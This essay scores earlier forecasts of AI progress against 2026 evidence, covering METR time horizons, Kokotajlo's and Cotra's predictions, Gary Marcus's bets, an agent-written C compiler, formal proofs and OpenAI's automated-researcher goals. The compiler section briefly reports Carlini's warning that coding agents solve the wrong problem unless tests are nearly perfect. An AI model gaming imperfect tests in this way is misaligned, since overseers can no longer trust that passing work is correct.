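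The number of examples of each length matters because longer examples take more compute to train on. Kokotajlo imagined 100 trillion short training examples, each about predicting the next moment. If each lasts a second, they total 100 trillion seconds of experience. Making every example a million seconds long (about 35 working days) would multiply the compute by a million. But Kokotajlo thought that 100 million or fewer of these long tasks would be enough on top of the short ones. They would add at most another 100 trillion seconds, so the total compute would at most double.

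Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines gave most weight to medium and long training examples. By November 2023 she largely agreed with Kokotajlo that the default route was to train models on short tasks and do a lot of tinkering. She still worried that models learn poorly from new experience. People evolved to hunt on the savannah yet can learn to run companies, but she saw nothing like that flexibility in GPT-4. She expected AI to be as specialised for coding as a grizzly bear is for catching salmon, with awkward gaps elsewhere.

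Evidence since 2024 goes against a hard bottleneck, at least for software tasks of up to a day or two. Horizons grew from minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years, and the doubling time shortened as tasks got longer. If each doubling of task length had required a prohibitive amount of extra practice, growth should have slowed.

This doesn't prove that practice on short tasks was enough. Companies trained agents by trial and error on mathematics, coding and web research, but they rarely publish how long those tasks were, so they may have trained on long tasks and found it affordable. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) reports that large increases in this kind of training did not cause any very large jumps. The doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, but he thought a single boost around the release of o3 could explain that.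 Steady gains fit neither a stall in progress nor the idea that a little practice on long tasks would quickly unlock tasks of any length.

Kokotajlo made that second claim in 2023, predicting that an AI that could work reliably for a day on many kinds of tasks would very quickly progress to weeks, months and years. The prediction is still untested because the 80% horizon for software was only about an hour in February 2026, and agents are far less dependable at most other work.

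A weaker version of the hypothesis, that slow or unclear feedback is a bigger obstacle than task length, may still be true. It fits METR's November 2026 findings of fast growth on checkable tasks and poor results on tasks that require judgment.

Games offer some evidence on Cotra's worry about learning from experience. During the dialogue, Erdil said he would move substantially towards Kokotajlo's view if an AI trained on other kinds of game became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to a ten-year-old's time. But *Pokémon* is an old game, so the model's training data may have included plenty of advice about it. In *Slay the Spire 2*, a newer card game, agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs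 two levels higher. Cotra judged this well below what a top player could do with 50 hours of practice.

### Kokotajlo in 2021 and Steinhardt in 2023

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes mostly from *What 2026 looks like* (2021), an essay he wrote 15 months before ChatGPT's release. It describes AI's development year by year from 2022, with each year's best guess building on the last. He expected that by 2025 companies would no longer compete mainly on model size and would instead run models for longer in "bureaucracies", arrangements in which one copy of a model calls on others and checks their work. Developers now call these agent frameworks. He also predicted that 2025 would bring agents that could use a computer, browse the web and run continuously for long periods, and that the age of the AI assistant would finally arrive in 2026.

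Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo thought he had been right about agents and their timing, but wrong about how companies would build them. He had imagined language models learning to act by playing games such as *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation. Companies instead trained them on maths, coding and web research problems. He had not realised that playing video games is expensive for a language model and would bring in little money.

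The essay's predictions about agents were on time but didn't specify task length. An agent that runs "for long periods" might work for 20 minutes or for a week, so the essay can't be scored on how long a task agents would complete unaided. Kokotajlo got the order of development right, from text predictors to chatbots to models that reason in writing to agents.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from Kokotajlo's essay. By its yearly figures, 19 were correct, nine were partly correct or ambiguous and seven were wrong, five of them for 2024. This is impressive for a story in which each year builds on the last, but the predictions are far from independent, and many would have failed together if language models had disappointed in 2023. People also remember this essay because it turned out well, and one author's record is weak evidence about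 scenarios in general. Kokotajlo defends the method by arguing that writing a story in detail shows whether its steps fit together, and he doesn't claim that every detail will happen.

Kokotajlo has since graded his newer scenario, AI 2027, which he and others published in April 2025. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which he wrote with two colleagues, estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027. The three forecasters now give less weight to time horizons, because they can't tell what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

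*What will GPT-2030 look like* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes a hypothetical language model of 2030 by extending measured trends in computing power, speed and test scores. Models in 2023 got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning. Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a "very rough" guess that the 2030 model could do several days' worth of human work before a person had to reset or steer it. At five times human speed, someone would have to check on it every several hours. In machine learning, it would run experiments and write up the results by itself, while researchers chose the direction and judged the output.

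If "several days" means three working days, Steinhardt's guess is 24 hours of human time. By METR's measure, agents have probably reached that already, since the best horizon was at least 16 hours in April 2026 and has kept growing. But Steinhardt was describing how long people could leave an AI to do real work unsupervised. The 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's data on real work was about two and a quarter hours in October 2026. If it keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 24 hours around March 2028. By this measure, the forecast is still open but looks about two years too late. On benchmarks, the gap would be larger.

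His best defence is that he called several other properties of the model his median bet, but not autonomy. He was also closer to right on the division of labour, since in 2026 OpenAI's agents were already running experiments, but very little of what they wrote was high-level planning.

When the essay came out, Kokotajlo asked where the figure of several days came from, because he expected a model that could reliably manage a full day to improve very quickly after that. He also argued that models would speed up AI research before 2030, so the abilities Steinhardt described would arrive sooner. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI had contributed to faster progress at Anthropic supports his second point.

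### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra used METR's time-horizon measure to predict that the longest reported 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. She reasoned that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which would give somewhat under 20 hours, and added a few hours because the recent trend might be faster.

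Cotra's forecast implies a doubling every 5.7 months, close to the 5.4 months that METR's older task set gave for models since 2023, so it was a fair reading of the data she had. Later that month METR published its larger task set, which shortened the figure to 4.3 months, and in February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By 5 March, less than two months after making the forecast, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. She expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's, which implies a doubling about every three and a half months.

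Cotra has erred in both directions. In December 2024 she overestimated almost all the 2025 scores she predicted for a set of AI benchmarks, but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In August 2026 she reviewed ten other predictions from that January, about games, event planning, video and mathematics, and thought AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had forecast. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

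The 24-hour forecast is for 31 December 2026, and it will almost certainly prove too low. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by then even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. With a doubling every 4.3 months it would reach about 68 hours, and with one every 3.6 months about 96, close to her revised figure. METR may not be able to confirm any of these numbers, because it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

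## Scoring the sceptics' bets on large bug-free programs

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a critic of deep learning, named jobs that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was writing a program of more than 10,000 lines without any bugs. He specified a date, a program length and a standard of quality, which is more than most sceptics offered before 2024. But human programmers rarely write bug-free programs of that length either.

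### Five tests and an offer to Musk

According to The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022), Elon Musk wrote of 2029 at the end of May 2022, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then". Marcus replied a day later with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000 that Musk was wrong.

Marcus's main argument in the letter is that deep learning handles everyday situations well, because it has a lot of data about them, but struggles with unusual ones. He thought this alone might keep AI from general intelligence for the rest of the decade. He also thought developers had no good method for building complex cognitive systems, so they often fixed one problem and created another. In his view, seven years might be too short to invent the missing techniques and turn them into products.

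Because "AGI" is vague, Marcus proposed five tests adapted from his work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The table lists each test with the probability Metaculus forecasters later gave that AI would pass it before 2030.

| What AI would not be able to do in 2029 | Metaculus forecast that it will |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on | – |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | 99% (January 2025) |
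| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | – |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines | 95% (September 2025) |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can verify | 90% (January 2025) |
| At least three of the five | 96% (January 2025) |

Musk would win if AI passed at least three of the tests in 2029, and Marcus would win otherwise. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass all three, because three separate systems would not be general. That is a fair reading of "general", but he wrote it two years after the offer, so a scorer should check whether it changes the result.

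The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's money, and within days other experts had raised the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on the foundation's website. Musk had not answered by 7 June 2022, when Marcus added an update to the letter. Nobody took the other side of the bet, so the talks about ground rules that Marcus asked for in the letter never happened, and he named no judge.

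The tests still work as forecasts that AI will not pass them before 2029, so Marcus is wrong about any test that AI passes well before then. He did not specify whether "in 2029" meant the start or the end of the year, and the end is more generous to Musk.

### An agent-written compiler

The coding test requires AI to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a "natural language specification" or through conversations with "a non-expert user". "Gluing together code from existing libraries" doesn't count. By early 2026, agents had written several programs above that size, of which the best documented is a C compiler.

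In February 2026, Carlini set 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work writing a C compiler at Anthropic (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). Each agent ran in a loop that opened a new session as soon as the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the others' and removed the file. No agent managed the others. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

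The program had to be longer than 10,000 lines, and the compiler has about 100,000. Agents pad their code, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate functions, but the compiler would pass even if four lines in five were redundant. The agents generated 140 million tokens, about 1,400 for each line in the final program. A line of code takes perhaps ten to 20 tokens, so only about 1% of their output ended up there. The rest was reasoning, commands and discarded attempts.

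A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts that had come due, thought the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, could probably pass Marcus's test already, because 10,000 lines is not a lot in some languages. Carlini's experience suggests this was too generous. Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project.

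**No gluing of libraries.** The agents had no internet access, and their compiler, written in Rust, depends only on that language's standard library. However, the build uses GCC, a widely used free compiler, for one step. On some processors, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit in 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60. The agents also wrote an assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable file, but these were somewhat buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. The 16-bit failure fits Marcus's argument about rare cases, since the agents managed the ordinary parts of a compiler but failed on an unusual requirement.

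Marcus's wording doesn't exclude a compiler that the model pieced together from memory of other people's compilers in its training data, though someone could object to counting it. Human programmers learn from existing code too.

Carlini wrote his specification in natural language. He asked for a compiler that had no outside dependencies, worked like GCC, could compile Linux and supported several processors, and he specified a few points of design. But he put most of his effort into the tests that let the agents check their work, and he warns that agents will solve the wrong problem unless those tests are nearly perfect.

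He also intervened during the work. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks that blocked such changes. When all 16 agents got stuck compiling Linux, each fixing the same bug and overwriting the others' repairs, he wrote a program that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler, so that each agent could work on different bugs. Getting the agents unstuck counts as help, so they did not build the compiler unassisted.

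A non-expert could not have given that help. A C compiler is also an unusually convenient project, because programmers have spent decades writing tests for compilers and GCC provides correct output to compare against, while a booking system for a small clinic has neither. Willison (2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers and was generally impressed by this one. Lattner concluded that AI automates the implementation of software, which makes design more important. The compiler therefore technically meets the "natural language specification" condition, but it is weak evidence about programs that agents might build by talking to a customer.

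### What "bug-free" requires

Carlini says the compiler is not bug-free. It passes 99% of the tests in most test suites, but it fails to build some projects and is "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler". The code it generates runs more slowly than GCC's with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limits, but new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

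A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that humans can't consistently write 10,000 bug-free lines from a description either, certainly not without testing, and suggested reading the clause as "no catastrophic bugs". Taken literally, the clause is very strict. If bugs fall at random, the chance that a program has none is e^−m, where m is the average number of bugs in a program of that length. A programmer who leaves one bug per thousand lines averages ten in 10,000 lines, and would write a bug-free program of that length about once in 22,000 attempts. To do so 80% of the time, the programmer could leave only one bug per 45,000 lines or so.

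Ordinary testing cannot confirm that a program has no bugs, because it covers only the inputs that someone tried. Formal verification can cover every allowed input. A person states a property of the program mathematically, a person or an AI writes a proof that the program has it, and a checking program checks each step. The classic example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 9,000 lines, which is close to the size Marcus chose. Verifying it took 20 person-years. Writing 9,000 lines at 100 lines a day would take about 90 days, so at that rate the proof took more than 50 times as much work as the code.

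Agents have made such proofs much cheaper. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to patch bugs it found. One proof, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

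That is a much narrower property than "bug-free", since a program that never crashes with a memory error can still add up an invoice wrongly. The proof also covers inputs only up to a limit, and Claude was checking existing libraries, not programs it had written from a customer's description. To pass Marcus's test literally, an agent would have to write the program, state formally everything it should do, and prove that it does all of this.

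The formal statement can itself be wrong. If a customer asks for "a discount for regular clients", the agent might prove that clients with ten orders get one when the customer meant five, and a non-expert couldn't read the formal statement to notice. Formal verification can rule out mismatches between the statement and the code, but not between the statement and what the customer wanted, which is where many costly software failures begin.

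Even proof checkers have bugs. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a flaw that made Lean, a widely used proof checker, appear to accept a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. Ilunga's team found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The flaw was in a function that extracts pieces of text. This function is outside Lean's kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid, so the flaw gives no reason to distrust proofs that the kernel has checked. But although Lean's developers care about correctness more than almost anyone, every stable version up to 4.33.1 contained the flaw.

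One successful compiler doesn't show that agents can reliably write large bug-free programs. Carlini had tested earlier models in the Claude 4 series on the same project, and most of them could barely produce a working compiler. "Reliably" should mean a success rate of at least 80%, and nobody has published results for agents on a large sample of 10,000-line programs.

Task horizons give a rough idea of when agents might get there. At 100 lines a day, 10,000 lines take a person 100 working days, or 800 hours. Starting from METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the dates are:

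| Success rate | Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 800 hours | Date if doubling every 3.6 months | Date if doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 6.1 | December 2027 | August 2028 |
| 80% | 1 h 10 min | 9.4 | December 2028 | January 2030 |

Marcus's forecast for the end of 2029 is close to the trend in the 80% row, so it is much better than its reputation suggests. The calculation may be too pessimistic about agents, because a team can write the parts of a large program in parallel, as happened with the compiler. It may also be too optimistic, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Neither row accounts for the requirement that the program be bug-free.

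### Manifold's "reasonably" bug-free

A Manifold trader rewrote the coding test in Marcus's letter so that it could be settled, and used it for the market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*. He called "bug-free" silly and untestable. He also dropped the rule about libraries because he didn't know what Marcus meant by it and wondered whether an AI would have to write 10,000 lines of assembly, a low-level language.

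| Clause | Marcus's letter | Manifold's version |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | None | No more than in a human's version, with many small bugs weighed against a serious one |
| Libraries | No gluing | As much use as normal programmers make of them |
| Kind of program | Any | Typical projects that a median programmer at a large technology company can do |
| Instructions | A description or a non-expert user | A description, with follow-up questions, tests and several submissions allowed |
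| Deadline | "In 2029" | The end of 2029 |
| Judge | None named | The market's creator |

The exemption for specialised work is the largest change. The creator said, for example, that an AI would not need to be able to write an efficient optimising compiler, so agents can fail on the hardest part of Carlini's project and still pass. But they must also match a human programmer on ordinary projects. The evidence from 2026 does not establish that they do, because project maintainers would still reject many agent-written changes that pass the automatic tests. The question remains open under Manifold's rules, but agents will probably settle it in the three years left.

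Its price in July 2025 was 80%. A Metaculus question with wording closer to Marcus's asked whether an AI would reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines before 2030. Forecasters gave that a 90% chance in October 2024. By September 2025, 237 forecasters put it at 95%.

Manifold's version is easier to meet, so it should have the higher probability, but Metaculus's is higher. One reason may be that a Manifold trader who bought at 80% had to tie up play money until 2030 for a gain of 25%, about 5% a year, which gives little reason to push the price up, whereas Metaculus forecasters don't have to lock anything up. They may also have assumed that whoever settles the question will read "bug-free" generously, in which case the 95% is partly a forecast of how Metaculus staff will settle it. All these forecasts predate the compiler and the verified libraries.

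### Turning published proofs into checked ones

AI has come closer to passing Marcus's test on mathematics than his test on code. Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians and skip steps that a reader can fill in. To formalise a proof, someone has to enter every step in a language such as Lean, so that the checker can trace the argument back to the basic axioms. This was very slow work for people. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) gives the earlier example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack oranges, whose proof took Thomas Hales and his colleagues more than a decade to formalise.

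In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days, and it has more than 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles's 1995 paper is 129 pages long but relies on many earlier results.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had £1 million and five years to formalise part of the theorem, compiled Anthropic's code and ran a separate checking tool on it. He writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his project's blog, that the code "checks out". The agents' argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but other mathematicians had already formalised the smaller cases. Buzzard thinks the work adds nothing to mathematics, since number theorists already trusted the proof. But he finds it exciting as evidence of what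 AI can formalise, because the agents worked through thousands of pages of literature from start to finish.

In October the company Axiom Math followed with a formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, completed it in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. This matters for Marcus's test because an AI that formalises arbitrary papers will meet mistakes and gaps, and these agents could work through them.

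Marcus's best remaining defence is the word "arbitrary". Each company chose its theorem, and mathematicians had studied both proofs for decades. A new paper in a less developed field may use objects that nobody has yet defined in Lean. Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, from August 2026, reports that Buzzard's team had formalised the statements, not the proofs, of only about 20% of the papers published in the *Annals of Mathematics* since 2020. But the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had to build a good deal of missing theory, so missing definitions slow them down but don't stop them.

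On a practical reading, this forecast's date was more than two years too late. On the strictest reading, the forecast can't be settled until somebody tests an AI on a random sample of papers. It would be surprising if agents that handled 15,000 pages of group theory could not pass that test by the end of 2029.

Marcus's overall forecast holds only if AI passes fewer than three of the tests. Cooking in a stranger's kitchen depends on robots, and that test may well remain unpassed after 2029. If AI passes the tests on novels and proofs, as Metaculus forecasters expected, passing either the film or the code test would make his forecast wrong. The 2024 rule about a single system probably won't prevent that, because the agents that write compilers and formal proofs run on general-purpose models.

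### The bet with Brundage

In December 2024, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, agreed to a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can perform eight of them by the end of 2027. The bet came too late to count as a pre-2024 forecast, but it reuses the coding test word for word and sets the deadline two years earlier.

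If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage has to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even, because 0.91 × $2,000 roughly equals 0.09 × $20,000. According to a note in the terms, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and should not be taken as a sign that Marcus has doubts. Both men pledged to donate their money whoever wins, so the financial risk is small.

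Forecasters were much less confident than Brundage that he would win. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance and Marcus 83%. If 17% was right, his expected loss was about $16,000.

The terms fix several faults of the 2022 offer. Both men must agree on a panel of judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if no company has tried. The C compiler would fit easily within those limits. The tasks can't require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed. Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks such as cooking so that the bet would not depend on robots.

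Alongside code and proofs, the list includes films, novels, legal briefs with no invented cases, short biographies without hallucinations, and new video games that the AI must learn within minutes or hours. The other three are Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so failing these three would lose him the bet even if agents write flawless software. The judges' taste also matters most on these three. For instance, AI has settled open questions in mathematics, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the panel would have to decide whether such a result is of that calibre.

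The task on video games looks hard too, given how poorly agents played *Slay the Spire 2*.

Marcus and Brundage softened the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The judges would choose 20 papers from different areas, and AI would have to formalise all of them. The papers would rely on definitions and theorems already in formal libraries, or within a limited amount of extra reading. This removes the problem of missing definitions but requires AI to be very consistent. An AI that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of formalising all 20, and it needs a success rate of about 96.6% to have an even chance.

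In 2025 Marcus added a forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct because AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not pass any four of the tasks. In September 2025, traders on a related market, listed beside Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, put the chance that any AI would solve more than four that year at 28%. Their forecast was on the right side of 50%, with a Brier score of 0.08.

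The bet stays open until the end of 2027. AI is unlikely to complete the coding task by then if "bug-free" is read strictly. But judges with broad discretion could adopt something like Manifold's version, in which case METR's 50% trend suggests the outcome would be close.

### Marcus on coding agents in 2026

Marcus's opinion of coding agents has risen a great deal. In his April 2026 essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gives that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and credits the advance to its hybrid design. A leak of the program's source code revealed that a 3,167-line file of hand-specified rules, with 486 branching points, controls how the agent runs. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to work together with explicit rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In a post that May, he called the agent's success "complete vindication", though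 "still not AGI" (Marcus, 2026).

Carlini's project partly supports this view. The agents depended on conventional software to detect their mistakes: test suites, automatic checks and an existing compiler. The Lean proofs also rely on a conventional checker. But although both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had tests, only Opus 4.6 could compile Linux, so improvements in the neural network mattered too.

A hybrid system that passes three of the tests before 2029 would still prove Marcus's forecast wrong, because his 2022 letter is about what "AI" will be able to do and doesn't exclude hybrids. Marcus would have been right that the field had to combine deep learning with other techniques, but he also doubted in the letter that seven years would be enough time to do so.

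Marcus has not moved his dates for general intelligence much. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises a 2026 onstage interview in which he listed better models of the world and better reasoning about time and space among the breakthroughs that AGI still needs, and expected them to take at least a decade. On 7 December 2026 Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026) reported that he said at a technology summit in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027. AI could still pass most of his own tests by then, because he now asks for abilities that the 2022 tests don't measure, but a scorer should hold him to the tests he wrote.

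## Scoring laboratory leaders' predictions of automated researchers

Several leaders of AI companies expected AI to take over much of their companies' research. The most specific of their pre-2024 statements was a goal OpenAI set in July 2023 to build an automated researcher and, by July 2027, solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI has since dissolved the team responsible for this goal and set new targets, one of which it says it has met.

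### OpenAI's four-year goal

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Companies did this mainly by having people judge a model's answers, but OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that people won't be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it work out how to align more capable systems. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

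OpenAI's announcement gives no date for the automated researcher. The four years, which end in July 2027, apply to solving the "core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment", and the researcher was a means to that end. It would have had to exist well before then to do its share of the work.

The date was also a goal, which OpenAI called incredibly ambitious and not guaranteed to succeed. But OpenAI was "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". That suggests it thought success was more likely than not if the effort took place, though it gave no probability.

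The effort ended after ten months, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%. If nobody has solved the problem by July 2027, the date will have been wrong, but this will be weak evidence about whether the original plan could have worked.

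### What the researcher would have done

Leike described the researcher in more detail three weeks after the announcement, in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*), where he also gave the deadline as "mid-2027". He wanted to hand over one kind of task after another until AI did 99% or 99.9% of the work. If AI does a fraction f of the work and takes no time over it, each person's output grows by a factor of

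1 ÷ (1 − f)

The formula gives 10 when AI does 90% of the work, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%, so the last few per cent matter most. It is optimistic because it assumes that the work left to people doesn't grow and that experiments never wait for computing power.

Leike thought the automated researcher could be useful without working for days at a time. People could give it small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiments, and chain them together as Auto-GPT did. Each task might take only a few thousand tokens. By this description, METR's time horizons are a poor test of whether the researcher exists, because agents passed the required task length years ago but do nowhere near 99% of the work.

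Filan objected that deciding what to work on is a large part of alignment research and seems to require understanding the big picture. Leike answered that people could put the wider goals into the prompt and judge whether a suggested direction looked better than their own, without waiting years to see how it turned out. This relies on research being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike believed it was, but acknowledged that experts disagree about which directions are promising. If they can't agree on what counts as a good suggestion, they will have trouble training an AI to make one.

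He expected the industry to automate ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing and running experiments, regardless of what his team did. The team's job was to automate the work particular to alignment, from choosing research directions down to deciding which script to run. That division has held up well. OpenAI's agents now write much of its research code and monitor its training runs, but high-level planning is still a tiny part of what they do.

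### Amodei, Legg and Altman in 2023

Other leaders' statements from 2023 concern human-level AI more broadly, and their wording makes most of them hard to score.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Governance of Superintelligence* with Sutskever and Greg Brockman. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. This can't be scored as a forecast, because "conceivable" is even weaker than "could", and the claim would not be wrong if nothing of the kind happened by 2033.

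Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that in two or three years (August 2025 to August 2026) a model could seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation. On a casual reading he was right, since by then chatbots could talk sensibly about almost any subject for an hour. On a stricter reading, the model would have to hold up against a judge trying to expose it, and the Metaculus question about a two-hour test of that kind is still unresolved. The statement can't be scored because the two readings give different verdicts.

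In the same interview, Amodei said he expected models to do most AI research only some time after they could pass for an educated person. That order has held so far at his own company, Anthropic, where Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026 by the company's own index.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Patel in October 2023 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a date he had held for more than a decade. By AGI he meant, roughly, a machine that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. His median date could be the start or the end of 2028, depending on how "by 2028" is read. If month-long tasks of 160 hours are the hardest part, horizons would have to double every 5.3 months to reach them by the start of 2028, or every 6.3 months to reach them by the end. Measured horizons doubled every 5.0 to 5.3 months up to February 2026. His date is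 therefore a reasonable extrapolation for software, but his definition of AGI covers much more.

| Statement | Claim | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and colleagues, May 2023 | Conceivable that AI exceeds experts in most fields and matches a large corporation's output | May 2033 | Not scorable |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Still open |
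| Amodei, August 2023 | AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | Not scorable |
| Legg, October 2023 | 50% chance of AGI | 2028 | Still open |

None of the four specifies a task length or a success rate. Only OpenAI's goal depends on AI doing research, and OpenAI set a date for the result of that research but not for the AI itself.

### An intern by September 2026

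In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. He wrote at the time that OpenAI might totally fail at this. These targets came too late to count as pre-2024 forecasts, but they show how the 2023 idea developed.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", up to jobs that would take a skilled person a few days.

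Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The objection about the definition is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI didn't invent the definition in September. In March, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. But it called the intern "autonomous", while in the September definition the intern works "under human direction". The change may mean little, since an intern can need direction, but it makes the target easier to meet.

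The lack of a published test is a more serious problem. OpenAI's post gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days. It reports that success rates rose between January and July, and that people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

According to OpenAI's October figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If the odds of success keep falling at the same rate as tasks get longer, agents would complete roughly 17% of three-day (24-hour) tasks without help, and perhaps a third if successes with human help are counted. Such a system can carry out tasks that take a few days, so OpenAI met its definition as written, though not the expectations of a reader who takes "research intern" to mean an assistant who usually finishes the job. If unassisted horizons inside OpenAI keep doubling every five months,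 agents will reach a 50% success rate on three-day tasks around March 2028, the date OpenAI has set for the full researcher.

The most widely repeated number from September is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced. eWeek points out that the figure shows how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

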